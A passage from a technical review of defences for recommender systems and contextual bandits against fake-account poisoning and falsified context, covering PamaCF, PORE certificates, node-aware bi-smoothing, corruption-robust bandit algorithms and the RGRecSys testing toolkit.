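| Yelp, random items | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Yelp, popular items | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| Yelp, DP Attack | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
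| Yelp, Rev Attack | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.045 |
| MIND, random items | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| MIND, popular items | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.016 |
| MIND, DP Attack | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

Ordinary adversarial training reduced the target's exposure in seven of the eleven tests and increased it in four. The increases on Gowalla are small compared with the variation between runs, but the one on MIND is not. So a platform couldn't rely on ordinary adversarial training to reduce the target's exposure.

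PamaCF limits the shift separately for each user, allowing larger shifts for users with longer vectors because the theory suggests that they can tolerate more. A user with a vector of average length gets half of the maximum shift, and one with a vector twice as long gets 73%. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) makes the related argument that an attack may affect only a minority of users, and that training everyone for the worst case can harm the rest. This should also apply to contexts, since an attacker who targets weekend evenings ignores most of the week, but a designer would need to know which contexts are most exposed.

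PamaCF had the lowest exposure in every row of the paper's table. The paper reports its average advantage over the best other defence as 45% in the introduction and 50% in the results, while the figures in the table average 49%. PamaCF also recommended better than plain matrix factorization when there was no attack. On Gowalla, it raised the share of users' later choices that appeared in their top twenty recommendations from 11.3% to 13.5%. In image recognition, by contrast, adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

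These attacks were weak even without any defence, reaching at most a quarter of one per cent of lists. They also didn't adapt to PamaCF. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, point out that researchers usually optimize attacks against undefended systems, which makes the attacks look less dangerous than they could be. The version of their own attack designed to account for a defence did more damage than the version that wasn't.

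### A guarantee from many small recommenders

A robustness certificate is a proof that an output changes by no more than a stated amount under any attack up to a stated size. This includes attacks nobody has invented yet, so an attacker cannot exceed that amount by adapting the attack within the size limit.

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certificate of this kind for recommenders under data poisoning. It draws many random subsets of users and trains a small recommender on each, instead of training one recommender on everyone's ratings. Each small recommender suggests an item to every user in its subset. These suggestions count as votes, and a user's final list is the $N$ items with the most votes. A few fake accounts can influence only the recommenders whose subsets include them.

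If $T(M, u)$ is the list that user $u$ gets from the genuine ratings $M$, and $M'$ is any version of the data with at most $e$ fake users added, PORE guarantees that

$$\min_{M'} \; \big| T(M, u) \cap T(M', u) \big| \ge r .$$

With PORE, at least $r$ of the items originally on a user's recommendation list stay there whatever ratings the fake users give, even if the attacker knows all the data and the algorithm. PORE calculates $r$ separately for each user and each number of fake users.

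On MovieLens-1M, Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 small recommenders on 500 users each. With 6,040 users in total, any one person appears in about 8,300 of the subsets and so gets about 8,300 votes. One can work out from their theorem how large a lead in the vote protects an item from being overtaken by an item outside the list:

| Fake accounts | Lead needed (votes) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 750 |
| 2 | 1,560 |
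| 5 | 4,460 |
| 10 | 11,300 |

With ten fake accounts, the lead needed exceeds the number of votes a user has, so PORE can't guarantee the whole list. It may still guarantee part of it, because an attacker who wants to replace several items has to divide the corrupted votes among them.

Smaller subsets protect against more fake accounts. With 100 users in each, a lead of about 300 votes out of 1,660 would be enough against ten fakes, but each recommender would have less data to learn from. Jia and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and say that the guarantee may drop to zero when fakes make up a large share of the users.

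In the paper's tests, PORE lowered accuracy only slightly and sometimes raised it. On MovieLens-1M, 27.0% of the top ten recommendations from a standard item-similarity recommender matched users' held-out films, compared with 26.3% with PORE. With BPR, another standard method, PORE raised the figure from 32.4% to 36.3%. These comparisons used subsets of 1,000 users, twice the default size for the certificates, although the paper reports similar accuracy for other sizes.

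An earlier guarantee, designed for classifiers and extended to recommenders, fell to zero with a single fake user on the larger MovieLens-10M. PORE gives stronger results because it considers several items together. Training takes a lot of computation, so Jia and colleagues cut the number of small recommenders to 1,000 for MovieLens-10M. The certificates are also statistical, because PORE trains on only a sample of the possible subsets. At the default setting, the chance that even one user's $r$ is wrong is at most 0.1%.

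The guarantee gives little protection against attacks that promote a particular item, which concern sellers most. Even if nine of the ten items on every user's list are certain to stay, an attacker could still put the target item in the remaining place on every list, for a hit ratio of 100%. Only a guarantee for all ten items rules this out, and at the default setting that is impossible against ten accounts, or 0.17% of the user base. Jia and colleagues restrict their claim to attacks that try to degrade recommendations in general. They leave a limit on how many users could see a target item to future work.

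### Certificates for more realistic attackers

PORE assumes that each fake user can rate every item. In MovieLens-100K, where real users rate 106 films on average, a fake user could rate all 1,682. Jia and colleagues suggest that PORE could give stronger guarantees if it assumed a limit on each fake user's ratings. Such a limit is plausible because a detector should easily find an account that has rated everything.

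*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adds such a limit. The method represents users and items as points in a network and ratings as links. It makes many random copies of the network, deletes some points and links from each, and takes a vote over the copies.

Deleting both is important. Suppose that ten fake users have five links each, and that every random copy deletes 90% of the links. The chance that all 50 false links disappear from a copy is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If the copy also deletes 90% of the users, a fake does no harm when either the account itself or all five of its links are gone. The chance that this happens for all ten is

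$$(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^5)^{10} \approx 66\% .$$

Genuine users and ratings disappear at the same rates, so each copy also contains much less useful information. Lai and colleagues report stronger guarantees than an earlier method designed for recommenders, apparently PORE. Their certificate also applies to changes made after training.

A certificate for factorization machines is more relevant to false context at the moment of a decision. *Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey, describes two ways to certify a model. One adds random noise to the input and takes a vote among the resulting predictions, which is difficult here because features such as "cinema" or "Friday" have no natural small changes. The other searches directly for the worst possible change. The survey cites work that does this approximately for factorization machines and can show either that a prediction is safe or that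 it isn't.

If there is only one context field, such as the hour of the week, a platform can easily find the worst case by calculating the ranking for all 168 values. In the earlier example, the morning vector puts the café first and the evening vector puts the ramen bar first, so no certificate is possible for that pair if the attacker can change the hour. A guarantee against any change of context is possible only for pairs whose order never depends on context, so a more sensible certificate would assume that the attacker can falsify some fields, such as the phone's position or the weather feed, but not others, such as the server's clock.

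### Splitting a guarantee by context

PORE's published tests ignore context. A platform could use it for weekend evenings in two ways, and neither preserves the guarantee at full strength.

The first is to run PORE only on people who have rated something on a weekend evening. Suppose this leaves 120 of the 6,040 users. With subsets of ten, roughly the same proportion as before, an item would need a lead of about 8% of a user's votes to withstand one fake account, close to the figure for the full data. But each recommender would learn from only ten people. Subsets of 60 would give each recommender more data, but the item would then need a lead of about 97%. With so few users, the subsets can't be both large enough for accurate recommendations and small enough that most of them exclude the fake account.

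The alternative is to train every small recommender on all contexts and hold a separate vote for each context. PORE's proof should still hold, because it makes no assumptions about how the small recommenders choose their suggestions. The required lead stays the same, and a single limit on fake accounts covers all contexts. But the actual leads would probably shrink. If 2% of users rate on weekend evenings, a subset of 500 users contains only about ten of them, so the small recommenders will disagree more about what suits those evenings.

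A guarantee averaged over all contexts would not show this weakness, but an attacker who has read the algorithm, a possibility PORE allows for, would know which contexts to attack.

### Bandits that allow for a budget of lies

Researchers use regret to measure how well a contextual bandit withstands an attack. The usual guarantees assume an attack budget $C$, the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards or contexts over $T$ rounds.

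Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, first consider a platform that knows a limit on $C$. They enlarge LinUCB's uncertainty bonus in proportion to $C$, because estimates from attacked data are less certain than estimates from the same amount of clean data.

Suppose article A has a true click rate of 0.30 and article B one of 0.20, and 99 visitors have seen each. An attacker deletes half of A's clicks, so A's estimated click rate falls to 0.15. With the ordinary bonus of 0.10, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.30. The site shows B to about 300 more visitors before B's bonus shrinks enough for the site to show A again. If the bonus is 30 times as large, A scores 3.15 and B scores 3.20, and the site shows A again after about four visitors.

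The larger bonus loses the site many clicks when nobody attacks. The site keeps trying B until B's bonus falls to about 0.10, which takes 100 views with the ordinary bonus and up to 90,000 with the larger one. Each of these views loses 0.1 clicks on average, so the larger bonus can lose the site up to about 9,000 clicks.

In practice a platform doesn't know $C$. Ding and colleagues therefore add a second bandit that chooses among possible budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The algorithm, RobustBandit, tries one budget for a fixed number of rounds, records the reward, restarts the lower bandit, and tends to choose budgets that have worked well. With contexts of $d$ numbers, the regret grows no faster than

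$$\sqrt{d}\,(C+1)\,T^{3/4} + d^{3/2}\, C\, T^{1/4},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If the platform knows $C$, the bound is $d\,(C+1)\sqrt{T}$.

The guarantee covers false contexts as well as false rewards, even if the attacker knows everything about the algorithm and reacts to every choice. It requires that rewards depend linearly on the context, that false rewards stay between 0 and 1, and that false context vectors be no longer than 1. For contexts, the budget counts changes to every option's description, not only the chosen one's.

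These bounds can still allow large losses. An attack on LinUCB can succeed with a budget that grows like $\log T$, which is about 14 over a million rounds. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the effect of $d$, the bound for that attack is about 15,000 lost rewards if the budget is known and about 474,000 if it is unknown. Once the budget $C$ passes about 30, the bound for an unknown budget exceeds a million and guarantees nothing. An attacker who keeps changing one visitor's context needs a budget that grows in proportion to $T$, so neither bound protects that visitor. Ding and colleagues report that a simplified version of RobustBandit did much better than ordinary algorithms in experiments, but that version doesn't have the same guarantee.

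Another approach gives less weight to records from unusual situations. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, weight each record by

$$w = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\alpha}{\text{uncertainty at the time}}\right).$$

A false reward does the most damage when the algorithm has seen few similar visitors, and the weight reduces its influence in those cases. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a record whose uncertainty was 1 counts for a fifth of its normal weight, and one whose uncertainty was 0.1 counts in full.

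This changes the bound to about $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ when the platform knows $C$. The budget now adds to the regret bound instead of multiplying it, which lowers the bound in the example above from about 15,000 to about 1,000. If the platform doesn't know $C$, it can set $\alpha$ to handle budgets of up to about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 over a million rounds. A larger attack may still cause losses in every round.

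The weighting protects against false rewards but not against false contexts, and it has the same drawback as pooling. If few people order from a certain district late at night, the algorithm gives less weight to their genuine clicks too, and learns their preferences more slowly.

R-NeuralUCB uses a similar weighting in a neural network, so it does not require rewards to depend linearly on the context. Its theory assumes a very wide network, and it is also designed mainly for false rewards. AdvBandit falsifies contexts instead, which may be one reason it still succeeded against R-NeuralUCB in about half of the rounds it attacked.

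### Testing each context separately

A platform that adopts any of these defences needs to know whether it works in the contexts an attacker would choose. Overall accuracy, like an overall hit ratio, can hide the damage. If an attack cuts the share of useful recommendations on weekend evenings from 30% to 10%, and those evenings account for 2% of lists, the overall share falls only from 30% to 29.6%.

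Separate figures for each context need much more data. MovieLens-100K has 943 users, so a slice with 2% of them has 19 people. With one tested recommendation each and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is 10.5 percentage points, so even a 20-point drop could be chance. With 2,000 test cases from the slice, the standard error falls to one point. Small academic data sets therefore can't support fine-grained tests by hour and place, but a large platform's own records could.

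Ovaisi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) published *RGRecSys*, a toolkit for testing more than a recommender's average performance. It can measure accuracy for a chosen group, change the mix of users in the test data, corrupt the facts a model receives about users or items, and alter or remove some ratings in the training data. They demonstrated it on MovieLens-100K with several models, including five that they class as context-aware, which here means only that the models use lasting attributes such as age and gender.

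A model that did well on one test often did badly on another. The training data were 74% male, and when Ovaisi and colleagues changed the test data to half men and half women, accuracy fell for all the models. Among the context-aware ones, DSSM, a neural network, was affected least, but it was affected most when they changed each user's age by up to 10%. Logistic regression, the simplest model, had the largest accuracy gap for women among the context-aware models, yet it was the least affected when they replaced 10% of the training ratings with random values. These results are a good reason to specify what a recommender is robust to when describing it as "robust", although the researchers warn that one data set and a few trials are too little for strong conclusions about the models.

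The toolkit's attack is also a weak test. It simulates forged requests by changing ratings at random, without promoting a target item or aiming at a particular context, so it tests resistance to noise. *Robust Recommender System* mentions another library, RecAD, which collects published attacks and defences. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) also presents a library for testing resistance to attacks.

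The corruption test comes closest to simulating a false context. It changes the facts only in the test data, as would happen if an attacker falsified them after training. Ovaisi and colleagues give the example of a user who hides their location with a VPN (a service that makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere). If the data included position or time, a researcher could use the same test to move users to another district or hour and count how many recommendation lists change.

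To test poisoning, the researcher would aim fake ratings at one slice, then measure the target's hit ratio and the accuracy for genuine users, both in that slice and elsewhere. Taking the same measurements without an attack is just as important, because a platform that pooled every slice almost completely would resist the fake weekend ratings very well but would also stop recommending the restaurants that really are better on weekends.
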